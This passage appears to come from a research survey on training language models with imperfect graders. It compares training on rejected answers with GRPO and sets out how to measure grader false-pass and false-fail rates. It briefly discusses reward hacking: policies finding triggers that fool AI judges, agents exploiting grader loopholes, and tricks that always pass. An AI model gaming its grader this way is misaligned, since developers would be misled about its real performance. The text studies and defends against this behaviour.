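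The training method makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards a passing one. The pressure on a rejected answer is proportional to

2 / (1 + e^(−0.1Δ)),

where Δ is the change in the answer's log-probability since the start of training. The pressure starts at 1 and fades as the answer becomes less likely. It is down to about 1% when Δ reaches −50, which for an answer of 1,000 tokens is a drop of only 0.05 per token. This keeps training from pushing endlessly against answers that the model has already abandoned.

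Training also multiplies this pressure by a weight equal to the share of the group that passed. In a group of 16 with 12 rejections and four passes, each rejection has a weight of 0.25, for a total of 3. With four rejections and 12 passes, each rejection has a weight of 0.75, and the total is again 3. If all 16 answers fail, the weight is zero and training skips the group.

Training skips such groups because a rejection shows what to avoid but not what to do instead. When one answer becomes less likely, others must become more likely. If some answers in the group passed, the model evidently has alternatives that might be right. If none did, the probability may move to new wrong answers, which training then has to suppress too. Without this second factor, the all-failed groups would have the greatest influence. The larger model did 1.2 to 4.4 points worse without it across the five sets of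 problems.

Training on rejections beat GRPO by 3.0 to 6.7 points in all eight comparisons on programming and logic. On mathematics, where the grader caught only 9% to 13% of wrong answers, it beat GRPO by 0.9 points with the smaller model and trailed it by 0.5 with the larger. The gains are more closely related to the share of wrong answers the grader catches than to the share of answers it passes that are wrong.

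GRPO was better when the model had only one attempt. On CodeContests, the model solved 37.2% of problems at the first attempt after GRPO, compared with 26.9% after training on rejections and 25.0% before training. With 512 attempts, training on rejections did best. The model then solved 67.0% of problems, compared with 51.1% before training and 48.5% after GRPO, which had narrowed the range of answers it gave. Training on rejections therefore suits a developer who can sample many answers and has a good way to choose among them, but it does little to improve a model's first answer.

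Those results come from the training problems, though training never used the complete verdicts. On three programming benchmarks not used in training, the smaller model averaged 29.5% after training on CodeContests rejections, compared with 23.3% after GRPO and 23.7% before training. A simpler method, which gives each pass a tenth of the weight of a rejection, reached 27.7%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from reducing the influence of passes rather than removing it entirely.

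Training on rejections also reduced the share of wrong answers among those that passed. On CodeContests, this share fell from 20.7% to 16.6%, whereas GRPO increased it. None of the experiments included a trick that always passes. Such a trick would never be rejected, so training could still favor it over honest work that sometimes fails. The method can also become unstable. The runs lasted at most 150 steps, and Xu, He and colleagues kept the last version saved before the model's outputs became erratic.

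### What a more accurate grader adds

Replacing a grader with a more accurate one often improves training less than the gain in accuracy would suggest. According to Gupta and Joshi, the AI verifier xVerify was far more accurate than a common rule-based checker at classifying answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, adding an AI judge to the rules gained 2.3 points but lengthened training by 25.7%. A judge that scored responses against checklists trained better policies than specialised reward models, although the reward models were more accurate on a standard test.

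Large differences in accuracy still matter. In one study in the survey, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. When graders are all fairly good, random errors mainly affect how quickly the policy learns, so a small improvement in J may hardly change the final score.

Removing particular weaknesses can help more. Gupta and Joshi report that training a judge to reject known triggers cut the average number of false passes over ten training runs from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge on two datasets, although new triggers still worked. In a study of agents that use tools, closing loopholes in the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the task completion rate.

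Weak tests are often concentrated in a few tasks. In Zhang's experiments on MBPP, repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 training exercises would have removed about half of the false passes. Some of the worst cases came from mistakes in the stricter tests used for comparison, so a developer would need to check both sets of tests before changing either.

### Measuring both error rates during training

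Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report f and m, or J with a margin of error, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. One overall figure is not enough, as an invented example shows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 20% | 90% |
| f | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| m | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy of the grader | 93% | 92% |
| Precision | 81% | 96% |
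| J | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The grader is now seven times as likely to pass a wrong answer, yet its accuracy has hardly changed and its precision has improved, because the policy gives far fewer wrong answers. J falls, but it would have fallen by the same amount if f had stayed at 0.05 and m had risen to 0.35. A rise in m would need a different remedy, such as having a second grader recheck rejected answers, so it is better to report f and m separately than to report J alone.

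These measurements take more work as the policy improves. To estimate an f of 5% to within two percentage points, a developer needs true verdicts on about 460 wrong answers. If only a tenth of the policy's answers are wrong, the developer would have to sample about 4,600 answers at random to find that many.

An audit at the start can also miss a trick that the policy rarely uses. The protocol therefore includes deliberate attempts to fool AI judges, separate tests of false passes and false fails, and a trusted score recorded alongside the training reward. A widening gap between the trusted score and the reward can reveal a problem before the final audit. Gupta and Joshi also ask researchers to state the grader's exact version and settings and to separately name the grader used for the final evaluation. Otherwise, a change in settings between training and evaluation could look like a change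 in the policy.
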